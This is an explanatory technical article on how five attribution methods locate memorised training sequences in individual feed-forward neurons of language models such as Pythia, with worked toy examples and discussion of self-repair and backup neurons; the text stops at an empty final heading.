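# Locating memorised training sequences in individual neurons: how five attribution methods work and compare

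## What it means to locate a memorised sequence in neurons

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it on very large collections of documents, and afterwards it can recite some of them. Given the opening of a software licence, a famous poem or a mailing address, for example, it may produce the rest. Localisation means finding the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, in this case the recitation of one passage. Its main practical use would be to remove memorised text. If a small group of neurons produced a private address, an engineer could switch off those neurons and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

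In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) compared five methods for finding the neurons responsible for a memorised sequence: Activations, Zero-Out, integrated gradients, Slimming and Hard Concrete. They planted new sentences in chosen weights to test whether the methods could find those weights, and they switched off the located neurons to see what a model forgot. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what a single neuron adds to a prediction and when a neuron counts as responsible for it.

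### The feed-forward block as a memory

A transformer, the architecture of all the models discussed here, keeps a running state for every token position. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, that state is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a stack of layers revises it step by step. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. If $x$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward block, the block computes

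$$h = f(Wx), \qquad o = Vh$$

and adds $o$ to the running state. $W$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number by itself. A neuron is one coordinate of $h$, and the number $h_i$ at a given token position is its activation there. A matrix times a vector is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, so the output also has the form

$$o = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

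where $v_i$, the $i$-th column of $V$, is the neuron's output vector. Training fixes the output vectors. What changes from one text to the next, and from one token to the next, is how much of each the block adds. Many implementations also include a constant bias vector in the sum, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes out, but the block adds that vector whatever the neurons do, so no neuron gets credit for it.

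Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the formula nearly matches that of a key-value memory, an older device that compares a query with stored keys and returns a blend of the values attached to them. Row $i$ of $W$ is the key, and the better it matches $x$, the higher the activation. The output vector is the value. They picked 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the sentence openings in the training data that activated each neuron most. Graduate students read the top 25 for each neuron and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. The pattern was often just a shared last word in the lower layers, and more often a topic, such as television shows, in the upper layers.

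The evidence on values, the neurons' output vectors, is weaker. For up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, the token that the output vector ranked highest was the token that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons showed no such match. The same experiments are also evidence against the idea that each passage is stored in one neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. When the layer's prediction did match a neuron's, the match often involved a very common word or a very short input, which suggested that single neurons may store a few common patterns.

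In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) worked out what one term of the sum does to the next token. The model turns its final state into probabilities by taking the dot product of that state with a vector $e_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. Adding $h_i v_i$ to the state therefore multiplies the probability of $w$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, by

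$$\exp\left(h_i \, (e_w \cdot v_i)\right).$$

A neuron raises a token's score when the dot product of its output vector with the token's vector is positive, and lowers it when the product is negative. One output vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, raises "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" together. There is also causal evidence that these vectors affect the output, since turning up only 10 of them cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. But the dot product measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. It leaves out the effect that a neuron in a low layer has by changing what every later layer receives.

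Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) extended the memory interpretation in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They hypothesised that particular feed-forward neurons express particular facts, and looked for them in BERT, a model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They reported about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, but they had adjusted a threshold until the average fell between two and five, so the number largely reflects that choice. Their work directed later researchers to feed-forward neurons and gave them a method for searching there, integrated gradients.

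Like Dai and colleagues, Chang and colleagues searched only feed-forward neurons, but they looked for memorised sequences rather than facts. A fact can be phrased in many ways and still count as the same knowledge, whereas a memorised sequence is a long string that the model must reproduce more or less exactly. Their search left out attention, which later work has also implicated in recitation.

### When a sequence counts as memorised

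The usual test for memorisation splits a training passage into a prefix $p$ and the suffix $s$ that follows it. The tester gives the model the prefix and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which repeatedly appends the most probable next token. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, called a suffix extractable if this procedure reproduces it exactly. In their example, the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with the right number, the number is extractable with four words of context. Exact agreement under greedy decoding remains the most common measure in research papers and in technical reports on new models, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

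Whether a model reproduces a memorised sequence depends heavily on the prefix. On an evaluation set weighted towards duplicated text, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but produced the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". An attribution method therefore finds neurons for a sequence together with a prefix, and a different prefix might well involve different neurons.

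Correct completion is also weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because a good model can guess some text it never saw in training. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a GPT-2 model trained on other data. It completed about 6% of them correctly, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, against 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that every claim of memorisation needs such a comparison. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token suffixes from outside its training data about 24% as often as suffixes from inside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length were false positives. A localisation method run on a suffix that is merely predictable will presumably return neurons for ordinary English or for counting,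 and its output won't reveal the mistake.

Chang and colleagues guarded against this by using a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix, and by requiring at least 16 distinct tokens in the suffix. They also allowed the model's greedy continuation to differ from the true suffix by up to 20 single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions. A *memorised sequence* in this sense is a training passage whose suffix the model reproduces exactly or almost exactly when given its prefix. The tolerance looks sensible given a later result. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sampled sequences from an existing list of passages that Pythia models were supposed to recite verbatim for 32 tokens, but could not reproduce the recitation for around 10–20% of them. They suspect small numerical differences in hardware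 and software.

In greedy decoding, each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next, so one wrong token can derail the rest of the text. Teacher forcing avoids this by supplying the prefix and the *true* preceding suffix tokens at each step, whatever the model would have written, and testing only its prediction of the next token. A model that misses one token out of 48 then scores 47 out of 48. If it misses none, the two procedures agree, because each correct prediction gives greedy decoding the same context that teacher forcing supplies. Below a perfect score the results can differ, and a model may score well under teacher forcing even though it could no longer recite the passage unaided.

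Most of the five methods need something smoother than a count of right and wrong tokens. Chang and colleagues use the *memorisation loss*, the average negative log-probability of the correct suffix tokens under teacher forcing:

$$\ell_{\text{mem}}(p, s) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(s_t \mid p, s_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the length of the suffix and $s_{<t}$ are the true tokens before position $t$. The loss is zero when the model gives every true token a probability of 1, and $e^{-T\ell_{\text{mem}}}$ is the probability that the model produces the whole suffix when each token is sampled from its predictions. The loss also rises when the model becomes less confident in the true tokens but still predicts them correctly, a change that a count of errors would miss.

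### One score per neuron, one list per layer

All five methods take a model, a memorised sequence and a number $k$. Each gives every neuron an attribution score, meant to express its importance to that sequence, and then selects the top $k$% of neurons in each layer. A neuron has a separate activation at each token position, but its score covers the whole suffix. The methods average or otherwise combine over positions, so a neuron that is decisive for one token out of 48 and unimportant for the others can get a modest score. Another drawback is that every layer contributes the same number of neurons, even if the layer matters little to the sequence.

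Even a small percentage quota can allow a method to select thousands of neurons. Pythia-6.9B belongs to a family of models with known training data that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues introduced in *Pythia* (2023) for this kind of research. Its configuration file, *pythia-6.9b-v0 / config.json*, lists 32 layers with 16,384 feed-forward neurons each, or just over half a million in total. (Chang and colleagues used the version trained on deduplicated text, which has the same hyperparameters.) At $k = 0.5$, a method selects about 82 neurons per layer. Chang and colleagues excluded the bottom layer because switching off neurons there damaged the model's memory of all sequences. Across the remaining 31 layers, a method therefore selects about 2,500 neurons for one passage of 80 tokens. Dai and colleagues identified four neurons per fact out of about 37,000 in BERT, a much smaller share of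 the network.

Chang and colleagues test whether the located neurons matter by setting those neurons' activations to zero and running the model again. They call this dropout, but *zero ablation* is a clearer name because the method has little to do with the random dropout used in training. It removes the terms $h_i v_i$ for those neurons from the sum above and leaves all weights unchanged. But zero is not always a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is about 2 on any text, later layers have adapted to that constant contribution, and removing it may impair the model in ways unrelated to the passage. Mean ablation, which substitutes the neuron's average activation, would preserve the constant contribution. Chang and colleagues list it among the alternatives they did not try.

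### A four-neuron example

A toy case with four neurons, A, B, C and D, makes the differences between the methods easier to follow. It concerns a single token of a suffix and assumes that only two candidates are in play, the correct token and one rival. The *margin* is the correct token's score minus the rival's, before the model turns scores into probabilities. With two candidates, the probability of the correct token is the sigmoid of the margin $m$, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

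$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad \ell = -\log P$$

The rest of the network puts the rival ahead by 3, so the margin starts at −3. Each neuron left on adds its contribution.

| Neuron | Activation | Length of output vector | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron's contribution follows from the dot products described earlier, taken with the direction in the running state that separates the correct token from its rival. This direction is given length 1. The output vectors of A, B and D point along it, so each of these neurons contributes its activation times the length of its output vector. C's output vector is at right angles to it, so C contributes nothing here, though it may matter a good deal for some other choice of word. With all four neurons on, the margin is −3 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6, the probability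 is 0.998 and the loss is about 0.0025.

The example leaves out later layers, which in a real model would react to a missing neuron and might cancel or amplify the change. Here the contributions simply add up.

### Active, necessary, sufficient

A neuron can be responsible for a memorised sequence in at least three senses. It may be active while the model reproduces the sequence. It may be necessary, meaning the model can't reproduce the sequence without it. Or it may belong to a sufficient set, meaning the model can still reproduce the sequence with all neurons outside the set switched off.

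C has the highest activation of the four and contributes nothing, so activity does not imply either of the others. Dai and colleagues found the same gap in real networks when they compared about four neurons per fact chosen by integrated gradients with a baseline of about four chosen for high activation. Setting the first group to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for the baseline. The baseline neurons also fired about as strongly on randomly chosen prompts as on prompts that expressed the fact, which suggests that they activate on nearly all prompts. The 29% fall shows that the attributed neurons contribute to the answer, but it is too small to show that the model cannot produce the answer without them.

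A memorised sequence can depend on a pair of neurons even when neither is necessary by itself. Switching off A lowers the margin from 6 to 2, so the correct token still wins. Switching off B has the same effect, and C and D matter even less, so none of the four is necessary alone. But switching off A and B together lowers the margin to −2, and the model outputs the rival token. A search that tests one neuron at a time will not directly show that the pair is necessary.

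Whether a set of neurons is sufficient depends on how reliably the model must recite the sequence. A and B alone give a margin of 5 and a probability of 0.993, nearly as good as the full set. A alone gives a margin of 1 and a probability of 0.73, which is enough for greedy decoding because it needs only a positive margin. If all 48 tokens of a suffix had that margin and probability, greedy decoding would recite it perfectly, but random sampling from the model's predictions would produce it only about three times in ten million attempts. A method that minimises the memorisation loss will therefore tend to keep more neurons than greedy recitation requires.

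A useful answer must also pick out neurons that are specific to one sequence, which none of this guarantees. Switching off the neurons should damage the target passage and spare other memorised text. Chang and colleagues exclude the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output because these are necessary for every recitation.

The five methods use different senses of "locate". Activations measures activity, and Zero-Out tests necessity one neuron at a time. Slimming and Hard Concrete learn masks, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 on the activations, that keep the memorisation loss low with few neurons on. This is closer to a search for a sufficient set. The deletion test always checks necessity, because it removes the neurons a method has selected. Even in the toy model, a sufficient neuron may not be necessary. A alone is sufficient for greedy recitation, but removing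 only A leaves the recitation intact because B can also produce it.

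## Scoring neurons by how strongly they fire

Activations, the simplest of the five methods, scores a neuron by the size of the vector it adds to the running state while the model works through the suffix. For neuron $i$ in a given layer, Chang and colleagues define the score as

$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t}| \, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

where $h_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation at the position where the model predicts suffix token $s_t$, and $\lVert v_i \rVert$ is the length of its output vector. The calculation needs one forward pass, meaning a single run of the model over the text, with no gradients and no training. Teacher forcing makes the whole passage available at once, and each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so one run yields the activations for all 48 predictions. This makes Activations the cheapest of the five methods. It was also the weakest overall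 in Chang and colleagues' tests, though it did well in a later study.

The model predicts the first suffix token at the last token of the prefix, so the average starts there and leaves out the other 31 prefix tokens. If a neuron fires on a name early in the prefix and attention carries the result forward, the recitation may depend on that neuron, but its activation on the name doesn't count towards its score.

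### Where the score comes from

Chang and colleagues adapted the score from the 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues, who had a more modest use for it. They wanted to see how feed-forward layers push a token to the top of the model's ranking, and to simplify the analysis they looked at only the 10 neurons in each layer with the largest $|h_i| \, \lVert v_i \rVert$. They measured a neuron's share of the layer's output as

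$$\frac{|h_i| \, \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_j |h_j| \, \lVert v_j \rVert}.$$

The top 10 neurons made up 0.24% of a layer's neurons and typically accounted for about 5% of this total, though the share exceeded 10% in some layers. So even the dominant neurons account for a small part of what a layer adds.

Chang and colleagues drop the denominator. This does not change the ranking within a layer at a single position, because every neuron there has the same denominator. It can change the ranking over a whole suffix, because the plain average gives more weight to positions where the lengths $|h_j| \, \lVert v_j \rVert$ of all the layer's neurons have a larger sum, while keeping the denominator would weight every position equally.

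The product $|h_i| \, \lVert v_i \rVert$ is the length of the vector $h_i v_i$. Activation alone would be a poor substitute, because its scale is partly arbitrary. In a layer that uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a neuron's row of $W$ doubles its activation. Halving the neuron's output vector cancels the change, so the layer computes the same output. These two changes would move the neuron up in a ranking by activation but not in a ranking by the product. GPT-2 and Pythia use GeLU, a smoother function for which the cancellation is only approximate, but the argument still roughly holds for large positive activations.

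GeLU is also why the score uses an absolute value, since it can output small negative numbers. A negative activation reverses the output vector, so the neuron suppresses the tokens it would otherwise promote. Geva and colleagues found such neurons among the top 10 in GPT-2. GeLU never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron with a negative activation needs a long output vector to reach the top 10.

### Size without direction

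In the four-neuron example, the score is activation times length. The cosine in the table measures how closely each output vector lines up with the direction that separates the correct token from its rival.

| Neuron | Activations score | Cosine | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method ranks C first, although C does not help the model predict the correct token. Switching off C leaves the margin at 6. Switching off the top two neurons, C and either A or B, lowers the margin to 2, and the model still predicts the correct token. The rival token wins only after the top three neurons, C, A and B, are all off.

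For a neuron with a positive activation, the contribution is the score multiplied by the cosine. The score is therefore an upper limit on the neuron's direct effect, which can be much smaller. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Pythia-6.9B's running state, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/64, so a neuron with a randomly oriented output vector would typically have a direct effect of less than 2% of its score. Trained output vectors aren't random, but ranking neurons by size clearly ignores much of what determines their direct effect.

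Neurons that add long vectors tend to have larger effects, but some of them strongly lower the score of the token the model eventually predicts. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 moved that token to the top of the ranking, where it stayed. For each of the 10 dominant neurons, they computed the amount it added to the token's score. The highest of the 10 values averaged 8.5 and the lowest averaged −4.9, compared with 0.2 and −0.2 for 10 random neurons. Ranking neurons by activation would place one that lowers the token's score as high as one that raises it.

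Real models also contain neurons much like C. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few last-layer neurons in GPT-2 with unusually long output vectors. These vectors point almost entirely in directions that have almost no direct effect on any token's score. They affect the output through layer normalisation, which rescales the running state to a standard size before the model turns it into probabilities. Adding length in these directions makes everything else smaller after the rescaling, so the probabilities become more even but their order hardly changes. Stolfo and colleagues call these neurons *entropy neurons* and also found them in two Pythia models.

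An entropy neuron can get a high Activations score on any text where it is active. Switching it off may change the memorisation loss, because the loss depends on confidence, but it will seldom change which token the model ranks first. A long output vector does not guarantee even this effect on the loss. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the same neurons kept their long output vectors in GPT-2 models after layer normalisation was removed, although the mechanism through which those vectors had influenced the output was gone.

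The score also does not use the model's prediction. The correct token $s_t$ does not affect the activations at the position that predicts it, only those at later positions, where it is part of the input. The last token of the suffix is never an input, so replacing it would not change any score. Because the score does not depend on the prediction, Activations returns a full list of neurons even for a passage that the model cannot recite, so it relies on an earlier check that the sequence is memorised.

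A neuron can also matter because it fires less. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines models that memorised wrong answers to sums, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers reset each neuron's activation to its value from before the model memorised the error and measured the effect. The most influential neuron had fired strongly for answers between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The second range includes the correct answer, 7,564. After memorisation, the neuron's activation on this one sum dropped from 2.07, while its broader firing pattern remained. A method that ranks neurons by how strongly they fire would therefore rank this neuron lower after memorisation, even though it had become more important.

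### Comparing with a neuron's usual activation

Some neurons are active on nearly all text, like those picked out by the high-activation baseline that Dai and colleagues tested on facts. Geva and colleagues found that the most extreme effects on the top-ranked token came from a small group of GPT-2's output vectors (1.7%) that promote either very common words or generally unlikely tokens. These were mostly active on very short inputs or when the next token was easy to infer, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. The tokens of a memorised suffix are also easy for the model to predict, so the same neurons might well be active on them.

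An obvious remedy is to subtract the neuron's average activation on other text, $\bar h_i$, before measuring the size:

$$A'(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t} - \bar h_i| \, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

The original score is the average length of the change that zero ablation makes to the layer's output when it removes $h_{i,t} v_i$. The new score is the same average for mean ablation, which removes $(h_{i,t} - \bar h_i) v_i$ instead. If C has an activation of 3 on all text and the other neurons are normally inactive, C's score drops from 9 to 0, and A and B rank highest. A neuron with an unusually low activation would also get a high score, as the one in the arithmetic example should.

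But if C fires only on this passage, its score stays at 9, because subtraction doesn't account for direction. Subtraction may also lower the ranking of neurons that recitation needs. A neuron that fires on all English text could be necessary for the passage, and leaving it on would protect other text but erase less of the target.

Several published methods make this kind of comparison, though mostly with other targets. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, divide instead of subtracting. Their score is a neuron's mean absolute activation on text the model should forget, divided by its mean absolute activation on text the model should retain, with a small constant added to the denominator. They can leave out the length of the output vector because it would appear in both halves of the ratio and almost cancel. They used the score to remove coding ability, switching off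 2% of feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculating the scores after each step. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family, this reduced accuracy on code by around 80% and accuracy on general text by 20%. The method was less selective in Pythia models. Coding is also easier to target than a memorised suffix in one respect, because there is plenty of code from which to estimate each average, while the suffix supplies only 48 positions.

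Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, did look for the neurons behind individual memorised items, but in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts. Some prompts make it reproduce a training image almost regardless of the random noise from which it starts. For each neuron they computed

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is its mean absolute activation on the memorised prompt, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation on prompts that the model had not memorised. They switched off neurons with $z$ above 5 or below −5, then lowered the threshold in steps of 0.25 until the sign of memorisation disappeared. A neuron with erratic activations has a large $\sigma$ and can escape this test even when it matters, so they also added the neurons with the highest raw activations where necessary. The contrastive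 score, in other words, still needed some help from the plain one.

Hintersdorf and colleagues then switched the candidates back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and discarded any that did not restore the memorisation. Often only a few neurons remained, sometimes just one. The final lists depend heavily on this last step, which tests the neurons' effects directly. The neurons were in the attention layers that process the prompt, so the finding may not apply to feed-forward neurons in language models.

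The results depend heavily on the comparison text. If the target is a famous speech and the comparison is random web text, the method may find neurons that respond to speeches in general. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, therefore paired each of 100 memorised texts with a similar one that Pythia-1B had not memorised. He ranked neurons by the difference between their mean activations on the two groups, divided by the pooled standard deviation. The activation of a single neuron in layer 10 separated memorised from unmemorised tokens with 99% accuracy. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly ranks neurons by the difference in their mean activations between memorisation and generalisation, and reports larger differences in deeper layers.

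Both rankings are meant to find neurons that respond to memorised text in general. Finding neurons specific to one sequence would require comparing it with other memorised sequences. Slonski's results also seem to include another quiet neuron. One of the layer-10 neurons he plots takes values as low as −6, with memorised tokens at the low end. GeLU cannot output −6, so these values were presumably taken before the non-linear function. If so, the neuron is almost off when the text is memorised, and ranking by activation would place it near the bottom of the list.

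### UnitMem, a measure from vision models

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, built a comparison across data points into a score called UnitMem. They studied networks that learn from unlabelled images to turn a picture into a vector. A *unit* is either a neuron or a channel of a convolutional layer, which applies one pattern detector across the whole image. For each unit, they average the activation on each training image over randomly altered copies of that image. They then compare the highest of these averages, $\mu_{\max}$, with the mean over all the other images, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

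$$\text{UnitMem} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

With non-negative activations, the UnitMem score runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every image, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. Like Activations, it needs only forward passes and no labels, but it starts from a unit and finds the image that activates it most, whereas Activations starts from a passage and ranks the neurons. A unit that, like C, fires at 3 on every input would score 0. However, the score doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations. A unit that reaches 0.01 on one image and 0 on the rest scores 1, even if nothing later in the network depends on it.

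A unit can have a high UnitMem because it responds to a whole class, not because it has memorised one image. In a set of 10,000 images split into 100 equal classes, a unit might fire at 1 on every image of one class and at 0 on all others. Leaving out one image of that class, the unit's mean activation is about 0.01, so its UnitMem is about 0.98. Wang and colleagues therefore also compute a score for whole classes, which would be even higher for this unit. Most units in the networks trained without labels scored higher for single images than for classes, but the pattern reversed in the later layers of a network trained with labels.

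Some evidence suggests that UnitMem tracks memorisation. When the researchers trained two selected units further on a single image, both units' scores rose. The average score fell when they trained a network with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one training example, although some units still scored high.

Their removal experiment is harder to interpret. Switching off the 10% of units with the highest UnitMem in each layer cut accuracy on a standard image-classification task from 70.4% to 53.0%. Accuracy fell to 58.1% when random units were switched off instead, and to 62.6% with the lowest-scoring units. High-scoring units are evidently useful, but a general loss of accuracy does not show that the network forgot the particular images those units responded to.

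## Removing neurons one at a time

Activations ignores whether a neuron affects the model's prediction. Zero-Out measures that effect directly, by switching off one neuron, running the model over the passage again and recording how much worse it predicts the suffix. For neuron $i$ in a given layer, Chang and colleagues define the score as

$$A(i) = \ell_{\text{mem}}^{\setminus i}(p, s) - \ell_{\text{mem}}(p, s)$$

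where $\ell_{\text{mem}}^{\setminus i}$ is the memorisation loss with the neuron's activation set to zero. A positive score means that the neuron helps the model predict the suffix. A negative score means that the model does better without it, so a neuron that suppresses the correct tokens ends up at the bottom of the list.

Chang and colleagues relate the method to occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2014) used to study image classifiers. Occlusion covers one patch of an image at a time and records how the classifier's confidence in the correct label changes. Zero-Out does the same with parts of the network instead of parts of the input.

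The program first runs the intact model to get the ordinary loss. It then sets one neuron to zero, runs the model again, subtracts the ordinary loss from the new one and restores the neuron, repeating these steps for every neuron. For Pythia-6.9B this means over half a million modified runs per passage, which took about 8.5 hours on one graphics card. Because the formula removes the neuron from the whole model, the score also covers the neuron's activity on the prefix, most of which Activations leaves out.

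For a given passage, each score measures exactly what happens when that neuron alone is set to zero. But a deletion removes many neurons at once, and their individual effects can poorly predict their combined effect.

### Neurons that back each other up

In the four-neuron example, the scores come from the margins given earlier.

| Neurons switched off | Margin | Loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
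| None | 6 | 0.002 | |
| C | 6 | 0.002 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| A | 2 | 0.127 | 0.124 |
| B | 2 | 0.127 | 0.124 |
| A and B | −2 | 2.127 | 2.124 |

Zero-Out ranks A and B first and C last, a clear improvement on Activations. But it badly understates the combined effect of A and B. Their scores add up to 0.249, while removing both neurons raises the loss by 2.124, over eight times as much.

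The discrepancy comes from the shape of the loss. While the correct token is far ahead, the loss is almost flat, so removing the first neuron barely raises it. Once the rival token is ahead, the loss rises by nearly 1 for every unit of margin lost. The margin falls by 4 when either neuron is removed and by 8 when both are, so the two neurons interact in the loss but not in the margin.

With a single token and contributions that simply add up, this does not affect the ranking. The loss always rises as the margin falls, so the neurons with the largest individual effects also raise the loss most when removed together. This may not hold over a whole suffix. Suppose two more neurons, E and F, each support a different later token, and removing either one lowers its token's margin from 2 to 1. The loss on that token rises by 0.186, so Zero-Out ranks E and F above A and B. Removing E and F together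 raises the total loss by 0.37, and the model still predicts every token correctly. Removing A and B would have raised it by 2.12 and caused an error.

Chang and colleagues similarly concluded that the effect of removing single neurons doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many. They based this on their deletion test, in which Zero-Out was not the best method for erasing the target or for sparing other passages.

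Testing every pair of neurons is unrealistic, since Pythia-6.9B has about 137 billion pairs. Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley method, described in the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), accounts for interactions by estimating each neuron's Shapley value, which is the average effect of removing that neuron over all possible removal orders. If A and B were the only candidates, each would score 0.12 when removed first and 2.00 when removed second, an average of 1.06. Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, but estimating them requires testing many different sets of neurons.

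### Self-repair

So far we have assumed that removing a neuron doesn't change how the others behave. In a real transformer, however, an ablation changes the input to every later layer, and some of those layers change their output in ways that partly compensate for the missing neuron. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared two measures of the layer's importance, its direct effect on the score of the model's top token and the total change in that score after the replacement. For most prompts and layers, the total change was smaller than the direct effect. One would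 expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer may also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

This was partly because a later attention layer increased its contribution when an earlier one was missing. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top token, also lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier hypothesis was that models learn to compensate from random dropout during training, which forces them to cope with missing parts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout.

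In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block and a smaller target than a whole layer, and tested the effect on ordinary training text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. Across a million tokens, many late heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's score was higher without the head.

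Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation rather than a backup component. Layer normalisation rescales the running state to a standard size. Removing a head usually shortens that state, so the rescaling leaves everything else larger, including the remaining support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% of the repair to this effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

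Feed-forward neurons also contribute to the repair, through what Rushing and Nanda call *anti-erasure*. Suppose an early component raises a token's score by 1, and a later neuron then lowers it by 0.7 as a result. Removing the early component also removes that reduction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

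Such responses may be common even when nothing is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer just below it adds. When they strengthened or weakened the lower layer's contribution, the correction grew or shrank with it. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions and Pythia was not included, so it is unclear how much this affects the models that Chang and colleagues used.

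Self-repair can change Zero-Out's ranking because it reduces some neurons' effects by a larger proportion than others. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they often stay at the top even after a large proportional reduction, and the errors mostly affect borderline cases. Those errors are less of a concern when looking for a handful of attention heads than for Zero-Out, which must pick 82 neurons in every layer, many of them presumably borderline. Measurements on heads and layers also don't show how much repair follows the loss of one neuron, which adds much less to the running state than a head or layer does.

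The hardest case is a backup neuron that stays inactive until another neuron is switched off. Suppose B sits in a later layer than A and fires only when A is off. With all four neurons available, the margin is −3 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 2. Removing A leaves it at 2 because B supplies the missing 4, and removing B also changes nothing. Zero-Out therefore gives A and B a score of zero, the same as the irrelevant C, and ranks D first with 0.186. Yet switching off A and B together puts the correct token behind by 2, while switching off D and any one of the others leaves it ahead by 1.

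Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a similar case in the smallest GPT-2 model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and three attention heads provide most of the direct support for that name. Removing all three changes the original margin of 2.57 between the two names by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

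Single ablations were a poor way to find those backups. Ranking the other heads by their single effects put a backup above a non-backup about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Gong and colleagues instead removed the three main heads first and ranked each remaining head $u$ by how much its effect grew:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{main heads removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{model intact})$$

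Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the model's output shifts when $u$ is ablated. A completely dormant backup can provably have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on those quantities in the intact model can tell them apart. The conditional method raised the figure to 94%, but it requires already knowing which components to remove first. With other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%.

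### What zero stands for

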